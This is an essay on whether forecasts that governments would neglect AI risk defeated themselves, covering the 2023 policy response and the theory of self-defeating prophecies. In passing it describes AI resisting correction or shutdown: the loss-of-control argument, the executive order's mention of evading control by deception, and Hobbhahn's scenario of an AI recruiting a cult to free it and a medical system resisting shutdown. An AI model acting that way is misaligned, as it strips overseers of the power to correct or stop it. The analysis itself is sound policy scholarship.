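# Whether warnings that governments would neglect AI risk were self-defeating prophecies

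## What did governments do about AI risk in 2023, and why is the cause disputed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk here means the possibility that advanced AI systems will do harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Before 2023, several of the people who took that possibility most seriously expected governments to ignore it or act too late. But between the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2023, governments held an international summit on the subject, the American president signed a long executive order on AI, and Britain set up a public institute to test AI models. Some of the people who advised those governments shared the concern of those who had predicted neglect. The prediction may simply have been wrong, or it may have been a self-defeating prophecy, meaning a prediction that fails because people hear it and act on it.

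### The risk, and who had warned of it

Writers on the subject usually distinguish catastrophic from existential risk by whether humanity can recover. A catastrophe could kill millions and ruin whole economies, but the survivors rebuild. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently prevents the survivors from reaching anything like the future they could have had.

AI might bring about either through misuse, where someone uses a capable model to help make a pathogen or attack a power grid, or through developers losing control of the system itself. The argument for worrying about loss of control is roughly that engineers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of programming them line by line, so nobody can tell what a system will aim at in new circumstances. If it aims at the wrong thing, correction or shutdown would get in the way of that aim, and a sufficiently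 capable system could find ways to prevent both. Critics dispute every step of this argument.

None of this was new in 2023. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter's notes list much of the earlier literature, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and a 2022 paper by Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI systems could end human control of the future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group in Berkeley, California, was working on the problem before any of these appeared.

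The same people often fear AI and expect governments to handle it badly, but these are separate opinions. Someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still trust governments to cope. Here, a "pessimist" is someone who expected governments to neglect AI risk, however large or small they thought the risk was. An "optimist" is someone who expected society to handle AI risk adequately in the ordinary course of things.

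### From ChatGPT to the AI Act

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The pause letter is dated 22 March, though *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from the Montreal institute Mila, gives the date as 29 March. Bengio, who founded Mila, was one of the best-known signatories. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also wanted new regulators, audits, and the tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power. The letter had no legal force, and no government imposed the moratorium.

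On 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal said that perhaps the "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs. He did not mention extinction in his opening remarks. The same record includes a remark by Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that the senators could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical", as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). The hearing placed no legal duties on the AI industry.

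Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Signing it did not commit anyone to any action. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The pause letter's signatories had wanted these three companies to stop their largest training runs.

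Next, on 21 July, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made a set of public promises, according to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers that included biological and cyber attacks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Biden, in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), called the commitments "real" and "concrete". According to the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they were voluntary, and the companies meant to keep them only until regulation covered the same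 issues. The commitments carried no direct sanction, but the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can pursue a company that breaks its public promises.

Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined the voluntary commitments on 12 September. The White House's fact sheet that day, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes the commitments as "an important bridge to government action", so officials did not present them as a complete response. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already gone further in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), where he called the commitments a valuable first step but said they had to lead to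 binding regulation.

In Congress, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine private "Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December, which Miller followed in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). Most covered topics such as copyright and national security, but the eighth was about "doomsday scenarios". Schumer opened it by recalling the pause letter (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). He then asked the seventeen guests, who included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, to give their probability that advanced AI would end in disaster, in thirty seconds or less. Several answered zero, while Bourgon gave a figure in double digits. Bourgon told Miller that he found it encouraging to have the conversation in the Senate at all. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any part of that session. The forums produced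 no law, and the hosts afterwards left the ordinary committees to draft bills.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the American measure with the most legal force, on 30 October. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and instructed the Commerce Department to make companies report on what the order calls dual-use foundation models. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as broad models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. It gives three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyber attacks; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which is the old worry about loss of control.

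Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty to report was to cover any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It was also to cover any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, which at full capacity would take about twelve days to reach 10^26. Developers would have to disclose their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a system. They would not need permission to train a model, and bad results would not oblige them to stop. Catastrophic risk was only one of the order's concerns. The order has eight guiding principles and long passages on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. It stayed in force until 20 January 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure,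 and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from NIST, the federal standards agency.

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named problems of control among the sources of danger. The signatories promised to cooperate, study the risks, act "as appropriate" and meet again, but the declaration did not oblige them to do anything more.

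The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first AI Safety Institute in the week before the summit. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, its purpose was to build the state's own capacity to test AI systems and research their safety. It could examine models that companies chose to share, but had no statutory power to demand them. The United States announced a similar institute during the summit, on similar terms.

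The European Union came closest to general legislation. On 8 December 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal on the AI Act, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). Under the terms in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must draw up technical documentation and summarise their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. The rules would be binding, but both institutions still had to adopt the text, and most of it would apply only two years after entry into force, as the European Commission explained in *Commission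 welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and Parliament revised it heavily in June 2023 in reaction to generative AI, according to CICERO's *AI Act*, a note from a Czech legal research centre. The pause letter came after the 2021 proposal, so it could not have prompted it.

The 2023 response consists of the government measures in this sequence, not the letters and statements. Governments were very active, but by the end of 2023 none of these measures had yet legally required any developer to do anything about catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose its reporting duty, and the European rules were further off.

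### Three senses of neglect

Did governments neglect the risk, then? The word covers three quite different failures:

- no attention: officials do not notice the risk, or do not regard it as their business;
- no action: they notice it and do nothing;
- inadequate action: they act, but far below what the risk requires.

By December 2023, "no attention" was plainly false of the American, British and European governments. Not all of their attention to AI was attention to catastrophe, since Blumenthal's greatest fear was unemployment and only one of the nine Insight Forums was about doomsday. But the Bletchley signatories explicitly mentioned catastrophic harm. "No action" was also false, unless only a law in force counts as action, because a president had used emergency industrial powers and Britain had set up a new public body.

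"Inadequate action" is much harder to judge. It compares what governments did with what the risk required, and people who disagree about the size of the risk will disagree about what it required. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone unless governments halt the largest training runs can see a reporting threshold and a communiqué as neglect, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary sees too much regulation already. A pessimist who predicted in 2020 that governments would never notice the risk can also say in 2024 that they have not done enough, which is hard to disprove. So it matters which failure each pessimist predicted.

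### The puzzle

At the eighth forum, Russell declined to treat Schumer's question as one about probability. "We're not just trying to predict the weather here," he told Miller; the people in the room were deciding what would happen. He was talking about doom, but his point applies equally to forecasts about governments. Unlike the weather, senators can respond to a forecast that they will ignore a danger. The pause letter's signatories complained that adequate planning for advanced AI "is not happening", hoping to change that.

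If pessimists predicted neglect, meaning no attention or no action, and it did not occur, there are two explanations. The prediction may have been wrong because politicians respond to what astonishes the public, as ChatGPT did, and would have done much the same without any warning. Or the warning may have worked, in which case the pessimists could have been right about what governments would have done without it.

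The fact that governments responded in 2023 cannot show which of these explanations is right. Suppose Anna thinks the chance of a response was 80% with the warnings and 80% without them, while Ben thinks it was 80% with the warnings and 10% without. They disagree about whether the warnings mattered, but both gave a response the same probability in a year with warnings, as 2023 was, so the response is no evidence for either view over the other. Deciding between them would require knowing what would have happened in 2023 if nobody had warned, which nobody can observe. The evidence has to be indirect, about who persuaded whom, what was already under way, and how governments have treated other new technologies that arrived without widespread alarm.

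The cause may also differ from one measure to another. Hawley's remark suggests that ChatGPT was enough to get a hearing, but it may not have been enough to get evasion of human control mentioned in an executive order.

The optimists face the same difficulty. In 2023 institutions noticed a new problem and started to deal with it, which seems to be what the optimists would have expected. But if the institutions acted because people had raised the alarm, that forecast came true partly thanks to people whose warnings the optimists had discounted.

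## What had the pessimists predicted, and what did they do about it?

A forecast that governments will neglect AI risk can be self-defeating only if it allows that warnings could change what governments do. Someone who predicted that governments would do nothing unless people pressed them can say that a successful campaign changed the outcome, but the same campaign would disprove a forecast that governments would do nothing even if pressed. The wording of the old forecasts therefore matters, particularly which kind of neglect each writer expected, by when, and whether they assumed that nobody would campaign.

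Three texts from before the 2023 response contain predictions specific enough to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote an essay in 2017. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote a post in October 2022. In December 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, published a story about the coming decades.

### No agreed moment to act

Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017 (MIRI, *October 2017 Newsletter*). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Yudkowsky was arguing against people who thought it was too early to work on making AGI safe and who planned to start once some event showed that AGI was close.

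Yudkowsky begins his answer with a 1968 psychology experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room. Five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, people fear looking foolish, so each stays calm and watches the others, who are doing the same. He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but that it gets people out of the building because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it.

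Yudkowsky predicted that no sign of AGI would convince everyone until AGI itself existed, and that people would never be able to act without worrying that they were acting too early. He argued that even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they built a working aircraft, and Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Sceptics can also explain away any single result. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought.

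This is mainly a forecast about researchers and donors. Yudkowsky extended it to governments with what he called the law of continued failure. If a country is incompetent enough to use a nine-digit number as the password for everyone's bank accounts, he wrote, it is not competent enough to correct course after a leak reveals a hundred million of those numbers. An institution already doing nearly everything right may learn from a shock, but one that falls far short will usually keep failing.

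The neglect he predicted was therefore inadequate action by governments, lasting until AGI arrived, whenever that was. His forecast did not depend on silence, but he did hedge it. He thought that Elon Musk's tweets about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's decision to speak openly about the risk had already widened the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice publicly without seeming absurd. He allowed that more such events might follow and change the situation ("It could happen!"), though he could not see how.

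Yudkowsky's central claim held up in 2023. There was still no warning sign that everyone accepted, since several guests at Schumer's eighth forum put the probability of disaster at zero. A side prediction fared worse. He had written that any general panic would arise by coincidence, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and would concern fairly trivial dangers. But the alarm of 2023 followed a real advance in AI, and the Bletchley signatories were worried about catastrophe and loss of control. He had also expected the heads of prestigious AI groups to still be deriding talk of extinction when AGI was almost ready, whereas three of the best-known company heads signed the extinction statement in May 2023. That prediction was about the last stage before AGI, though, and nobody can yet say whether 2023 belonged to it.

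Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, had questioned the whole picture earlier. Grace (2021) took Yudkowsky to mean that no development in AI would make alarm about AGI socially acceptable instead of embarrassing. She replied that people don't usually need a single such moment. Evidence builds up, the discussion gets louder, and a few brave people speak early and put up with the embarrassment. That is closer to what happened in 2023, when a letter, a hearing and a statement followed one another over ten weeks. Her account also gives the people who speak early a useful role. Yudkowsky's experiment can be read the same way, since a student will act when the others in the room stop pretending to be calm.

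### Incidents that everyone forgets

Two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Hobbhahn (2022) published *The next decades might be wild*, a decade-by-decade description of what he would expect to see if AI transformed the economy from about the mid-2030s. Governments do badly in every decade he describes.

In Hobbhahn's story, overwhelmed officials are "unable to pass any foundational legislation" up to 2030 because they spend their time dealing with scams, cyber attacks, liability disputes and discrimination. The long-term risks rarely reach the legislative agenda. In the 2030s hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it. Somebody uses the model to make a pathogen and releases it at Dubai airport, killing about a thousand people. Legislators pass no major law, and the news moves on after a week. Another AI system tries to found a cult that will break into its data centre and free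 it. A medical system resists being turned off so effectively that people have to destroy the building. The public forgets these incidents as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Governments eventually respond to public demand with AI safety laws that improve their poll ratings but achieve almost nothing else.

In this report's terms, Hobbhahn forecasts no action until 2030, at least on the risks that matter most, and inadequate action in the decade after. The forecast assumes that people will campaign for action, with thousands of full-time researchers in the AI safety movement and several political allies who understand the problem and want to act. They fail because the subject gets caught up in the culture wars, and each bill picks up so many unrelated provisions that little of its original purpose survives.

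Hobbhahn said he had low confidence in the exact scenarios, so it would be unfair to judge him as if they were firm predictions. In April 2023 he added a note that the timelines were too long and that many events he had placed in the 2030s might happen before 2030. He did not revise what he had written about governments.

One of his predictions looked doubtful within a year of his story, when European negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The Act looks like foundational legislation, unless one thinks it too weak to count. He was more accurate about unrelated provisions. Biden's executive order covered the evasion of human control alongside consumer protection and workers' rights, although the reporting requirement for large training runs remained intact.

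Stefan Schubert objected to the forgotten pathogen in Hobbhahn's story. Schubert writes on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people concerned about AI. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he had already argued that forecasters too often assume people will sleepwalk into a disaster, when people tend to act once they are pressed. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) quotes his comment on the story. Schubert wrote that an oil spill upsets people, but they understand it and do not normally worry that it will lead to many more. He thought a thousand deaths from a new and poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

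Barnett thought that the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point, and I think he was right, although they did not test it directly, because Schubert was talking about the reaction to a disaster and AI had not caused one. But governments held a summit and issued an executive order when the main development had been an impressive chatbot. If that was enough to get their attention, I find it hard to believe that a disaster that killed a thousand people would hold it for only a week.

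### The rehearsal with dangerous pathogens

Soares's post of October 2022 is about warning shots, accidents bad enough to alarm people but small enough to leave them time to act. Many people who feared AI were counting on one to persuade governments to take the risk seriously. Soares thought the COVID-19 pandemic had just tested whether a warning shot would have that effect.

Early in 2021 Soares had advised effective altruists to do everything they could to make governments sane about biological risk, as practice for AI. He chose gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, as the test case. COVID had killed tens of millions of people by his count and cost trillions of dollars, so everyone had seen what a pandemic does, whether or not a laboratory was involved in this one. If governments could not agree to ban such research even then,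 Soares argued, they would not manage to coordinate on AI. That would be much harder, because public money pays for much of the research on pathogens and only a handful of scientists badly want to do it, while AI has enormous commercial forces behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. By October 2022, despite what he called valiant effort, his side had achieved "approximately nothing", and the American government was still funding gain-of-function research.

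Soares then considered two replies. One was that AI might need only small and imprecise interventions from government, a view he said he did not really understand and doubted he could state fairly. The other was that effective altruists had been working on pandemic policy for only a few years, so officials had little reason to pick out their voices from all the others. In twenty years the same advisers would be much more senior and might get much more done, on pandemics or on AI. Soares had some sympathy with this, but he was sceptical that sane advisers have much real impact. He wanted a way to test the idea as decisively as COVID had tested the idea that governments respond well to warning shots. He thought anyone relying on such advisers should explain why they would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

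Soares predicted inadequate action. He set no deadline, and the year 2041 is part of an illustration. He assumed that there would be a campaign, since his evidence was that people had campaigned and failed. If advisers inside government did help to bring about the executive order or the summit, they came close to running the test that Soares wanted, and the result went against him. He could not adopt the most flattering reading of 2023, that they had falsified an otherwise correct forecast, because he had forecast that they would make little difference.

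He would have two better defences. He predicted that governments would not respond sanely, and a reporting threshold may fall well short of what he would call sane. Also, no AI disaster took place in 2023, so that year provides little evidence of how governments behave after one.

Readers attacked the analogy at once. Some pointed out that COVID was a single case, and that governments had done well with the Y2K computer bug and ozone-depleting chemicals. One who had worked on British policy during the pandemic came away thinking that influence was fairly easy to get. Others asked what the valiant effort had consisted of, since nobody had listed any campaigns. Another objection was that governments already knew how to do some of what campaigners wanted on AI, such as restricting China's access to technology, and took AI more seriously as a matter of national security. Even one sympathetic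 commenter said the best counterargument was that governments can be competent at a hard thing while failing at an easier one, which might justify a hope of perhaps 10% that they would behave sanely about AGI. Soares gave no estimate of his own.

The pathogen case has since shifted a little. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument and say that gain-of-function research continues largely unhindered around the world. In a note, they add that the United States now seems inclined to end public funding for it. This is some way short of a global ban and came five years after the pandemic began, but it is a change in the country whose funding Soares had complained about.

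By 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky had changed their forecast more than their example. They wrote that a minor AI catastrophe could lead to a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if people in governments around the world were already prepared to use the catastrophe to push for one. Their precedent was the invasion of Iraq. Some American officials had wanted to topple the Iraqi government before the attacks of September 2001, and they used the attacks as an excuse, although Iraq had little to do with them. This is a conditional forecast that a warning shot will achieve little unless people prepare for it. In 2022 Soares had doubted that well-placed advisers mattered much, but three years later he and Yudkowsky were saying that a good outcome would depend on roughly such people. A successful campaign would be consistent with the new forecast, but it would not make the old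 one correct.

### Did the standard move?

MIRI (2024) admitted a mistake in its January *Mission and Strategy Update*. Malo Bourgon reported that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than the institute expected, and that their responses had been "pretty reasonable". His examples were Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Schumer's question to the eighth forum, which MIRI would not have predicted at the start of that year.

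Bourgon listed several causes, including ChatGPT, the public statements of Hinton and Bengio, and what he called the "moderate success" of MIRI's own communications. People at MIRI have an obvious interest in believing that their warnings worked, but the last claim is still some evidence of what they had expected. Others had also expected little. In the discussion of Soares's post, one reader had linked to a prediction market where bettors put a 7% chance on some prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

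So MIRI took back only the part of its pessimism that concerned attention. Bourgon wrote that the situation looked "a little less bleak", but that policy work, while it looked better than every other plan, was still very unlikely to save anyone. By August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were writing in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025) that governments had "yet to muster anything approaching a serious response". They described politicians who believed the companies had their AI under control, and people in the companies who believed regulation would fix the problem.

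The dates mostly count against a critic's fair suspicion that the pessimists changed their standard, first saying that governments would not notice AI risk and then, when governments did, saying that it did not count. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article set out the least that he thought could prevent disaster, an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs under an international agreement with real enforcement. He published it before the voluntary commitments, the executive order and the summit, so he cannot have raised his demands in order to dismiss them. In May 2024 MIRI was still asking for the same thing. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, it called for governments to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide and worried that ordinary politics would reduce legislation to "ineffective compromises" (MIRI, 2024). Even earlier, the law of continued failure was already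 about whether institutions would act competently, and Soares used the word "sane" in 2022.

But before March 2023 neither man had said what a competent or sane response to AI would be. A reader of the 2017 essay could not have told whether an executive order with a reporting threshold would count against it. Yudkowsky's gloomiest sentence in that essay, that in the average case people would not act at all until it was essentially over, sounds like a forecast of no action. Anyone who read it that way had good reason to think by the end of 2023 that it had failed, unless the end was already very near.

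The standard, then, was always whether government action would be adequate, though nobody wrote it down until early 2023. If there has been no serious response, the forecast of inadequate action has not failed, so it was not a self-defeating prophecy. The expectation that policymakers would hardly listen did fail. The pessimists can claim that their warnings made policymakers listen and that they were right about adequacy, but these claims concern two different forecasts.

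### Whether the forecast kept people quiet

The prediction of neglect might also have been self-fulfilling. If people who feared AI thought governments would never listen, they may not have bothered to talk to them, and governments that heard from nobody would then have done nothing.

MIRI's own history fits this fairly well. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided that this was wrong, and the institute turned to what became known as the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to aim at what people want. For the next two decades it worked first to build a community of interested people and then on technical research. The people it tried to persuade were mostly those who might do that research. MIRI says an international agreement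 had seemed so obviously hard to get and enforce that the institute placed much more hope in a technical solution, even though technical progress had been slight.

In December 2020 Soares announced that MIRI's main research programme had largely failed and that the organisation was looking for other plans. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better ideas, debating with others in the field and writing up its views. It made policy a priority only in 2023, after ChatGPT, when the public turned out to be willing to listen. Bourgon said MIRI made the change because hope of a technical solution in time had fallen further and communication was going better than expected. A low opinion of governments was probably one reason MIRI had not turned to policy sooner.

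Grace made a broader complaint in December 2022, in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people who believed AI might kill everyone had given surprisingly little thought to trying to slow it down, and that they tended to dismiss the idea as impractical or too radical before anyone had examined it properly. She answered that societies already hold back many valuable technologies, so restraint is more ordinary than her colleagues supposed. She was writing within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before any government response had supported her argument.

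MIRI said in its communications strategy that many people who had long known about the risk had kept silent or spoken only to other insiders, and it asked them to start talking to their friends and families. Under Barnett's post, one commenter recalled that much early work on AI safety seemed to assume the technology would arrive without any political reaction. Another thought that pessimism had made people ineffective. These are recollections, and the first commenter admitted to relying on social experience and intuition.

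They mention other reasons for avoiding politics. Some of the early community had libertarian leanings, and many had absorbed an old norm against discussing politics, which they may have taken further than Yudkowsky intended. People who dislike regulation have a reason to stay out of Washington even if they don't expect governments to neglect AI risk. Pessimism also did not stop everyone from engaging with governments. Soares's low opinion of governments came partly from watching people who had tried, on his advice, to influence them. Some organisations were already placing advisers in government by late 2022, and one reader who broadly agreed with Soares's post reported that far more people at effective altruist conferences were interested in AI policy than in policy on biological risk.

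It is unclear whether governments would have listened if MIRI had approached them in 2018. Yudkowsky noticed in 2023 that many people with no background in the subject reacted quite sensibly when they first heard about it. If they would have reacted the same way five years earlier, MIRI had wasted those years by assuming the worst. But by Hawley's account, even 2022 would have been too early for a Senate hearing. In 2018 there was no ChatGPT to show a senator, and MIRI's researchers might have got only a polite meeting. MIRI took up policy work because people had begun to listen, so its campaign, at least in the first months of 2023, was partly a result of the change in opinion it later claimed to have contributed to.

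## When does a prediction defeat itself?

A prediction about people depends on what they will do, but hearing it can easily change what they do. Scholars have argued since the 1920s over whether anyone can make such predictions accurately, and later over how to classify the ones that fail.

### From bank runs to wheat prices

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), the most famous text on the subject, begins with an imaginary bank that is sound in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and within two days the bank fails because enough people believed the rumour. Merton, an American sociologist, thought this could happen only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

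The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" predates Merton. Shapiro (2012), in *Antedating of "Self-Fulfilling Prophecy"*, traced it to an 1842 medical journal, in which a writer warned that a doctor who says within a patient's hearing that death is likely may help cause it.

For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that provokes behaviour that makes it true. He was most troubled that the prophet then cites events as proof of having been right all along. His main example was racial discrimination in American trade unions. White unionists excluded Black workers, saying they were strike-breakers, and some of the excluded workers, who had few other ways to get a job, broke strikes. Merton thought the exclusion came first, since strike-breaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared where unions had begun to admit them.

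In a footnote, Merton described the self-defeating kind, which he called the "suicidal prophecy". It fails because it changes behaviour from what it would have been "had the prophecy not been made". For a general statement, he referred readers to his 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. The mistake to avoid here is the opposite of the one for self-fulfilling prophecies. Critics cite events as proof that the prophet was wrong all along, when he may have been right about what would have happened if he had kept quiet. Merton could compare industries whose unions had changed their minds with industries whose unions had not, but there is no such comparison for 2023.

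Philosophers took up the subject in the 1960s. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes the standard example from a 1963 article by Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe him and use their land for something else, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise a little. Buck called such predictions reflexive and gave four conditions for them. First, the prediction's truth value would have been different if it had been private instead of public, or public instead of private. Second, the relevant people would not have held the beliefs they acted on without its publicity. Third, they believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it. Fourth, something about its publicity or the consequences was abnormal, or at least surprised somebody.

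Ten years later Romanos proposed a simpler definition, under which a prediction is reflexive if how someone formulates and spreads it helps make it true or false. Kopec (2011) dropped formulation and required only that publishing the prediction change the probability of the predicted event. Neither definition refers to beliefs, and Harel thinks this makes them too broad. He imagines a scientist who publishes an article predicting how many newspaper stories about scientific articles will appear. Editors with no opinion on whether the prediction is right cover his article because the topic is fashionable, and the extra stories change the total. Romanos and Kopec would have to call the prediction reflexive, though nobody reacted to its content.

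### Four conditions

For the AI case it is best to keep Buck's emphasis on belief and drop his requirement of surprise. A prediction defeats itself when all of these are true:

1. Somebody made the prediction known.
2. People with the power to act, or people who moved them, believed it.
3. They acted because of it.
4. Without it, the predicted outcome would have occurred.

A warning can work whether or not the result surprises anyone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the machine-learning research, gives doctors predicting illness in order to prevent it as an example of predictions meant to influence events. If a patient takes the pills and stays well, as everyone expected, the prediction has still failed because somebody acted on it.

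To meet the first condition, a prediction must be known to somebody who can affect the outcome. Yudkowsky, Soares and Hobbhahn all published on open websites, but that alone does not show that their predictions reached such a person. An essay that only AI safety researchers read in 2017 cannot have changed a minister's mind that year, although someone may have passed its argument on to the minister six years later.

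The requirement that people believe the prediction is harder to meet than it seems, because a minister may accept that AI is dangerous without having heard that governments would neglect the danger. If he then founds an institute, the warning about AI has worked, but the prediction about governments has not defeated itself, because it did not influence him.

The prediction of neglect could have worked through campaigners instead. A donor who thinks officials will ignore AI unless somebody explains it to them has a good reason to pay for that work. This is why the second condition includes people who moved officials to act. But a prediction that effort is futile cannot defeat itself through the people who believe it, because they stop trying. Soares, for example, wrote in 2022 that advisers were unlikely to achieve much, and a donor who believed him had a reason to spend the money on something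 else.

The prediction "governments will neglect AI unless somebody presses them" does not, strictly speaking, defeat itself if somebody presses them and they act, because it covers only the case where nobody presses them. Only the unconditional prediction, "governments will neglect AI", turns out false. People often state the unconditional prediction when they mean the conditional one, and then a successful campaign makes them look more wrong than they were.

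The third condition, that people acted because of the prediction, excludes cases like Harel's newspaper editors. An official who noticed the fuss over Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* might have decided that voters wanted to see the government act on AI, without believing any of the article. The article would then have helped cause the response, which matters to the history of 2023. But because the official was reacting to its popularity, the response would not be evidence that the article's argument persuaded anyone in power.

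The fourth condition can fail even when the other three hold. Suppose a minister reads a prediction of neglect in May, believes it and sets up a testing institute. If ChatGPT would have led her to set up the same institute in July anyway, the prediction mainly changed the date. Whether the prediction defeated itself then depends on its deadline. It did if it said the government would do nothing by June, but if it said the end of the year, it would have been wrong even if she had never read it.

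Following Kopec, we can treat the fourth condition as a matter of degree, since nobody can be certain what would have happened without the warnings. In the earlier example, Ben thought the warnings cut the probability of neglect from 90% to 20%, which is close to a pure case of self-defeat. Anna thought they made no difference, so for her the condition fails completely. Most people who have thought about 2023 are presumably somewhere between them.

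### Three look-alikes

A failed prediction can resemble a self-defeating one closely, and the resemblance flatters the forecaster.

Sometimes the forecaster prevents the outcome herself. A researcher might privately expect her government to ignore loss of control, then join a ministry and draft the relevant clause. Her prediction fails because of what she did, and nobody else had to hear it. In Harel's example, a scholar predicts how many articles will appear in a certain group of journals, then publishes the prediction in one of them and so changes the total. The difference between a forecaster's actions and her forecast matters for AI because some of the people who had expected little from governments also went to talk to them. If Bourgon changed a senator's mind at the eighth forum, the cause was his testimony rather than MIRI's old pessimism. A forecaster in this position also has less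 excuse for being wrong than the wheat economist, because she knows her own plans and could have allowed for them, even if she doesn't know how strangers will react to her forecast.

In other cases one shared worry produces both the forecast and the remedy. Suppose two students read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015. One writes a gloomy essay about how governments will never cope. The other joins the civil service and in 2023 helps design an institute for testing AI models. The institute would have opened without the essay, but a historian might easily conclude that the essay influenced it, because the essay came first and uses the same vocabulary as the institute's founding documents. ChatGPT could likewise have prompted both the pause letter's complaint that planning was not happening and the Senate hearing less than two months later. The order of events can't rule out a shared cause;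 that takes evidence that particular people read the forecast and changed their plans.

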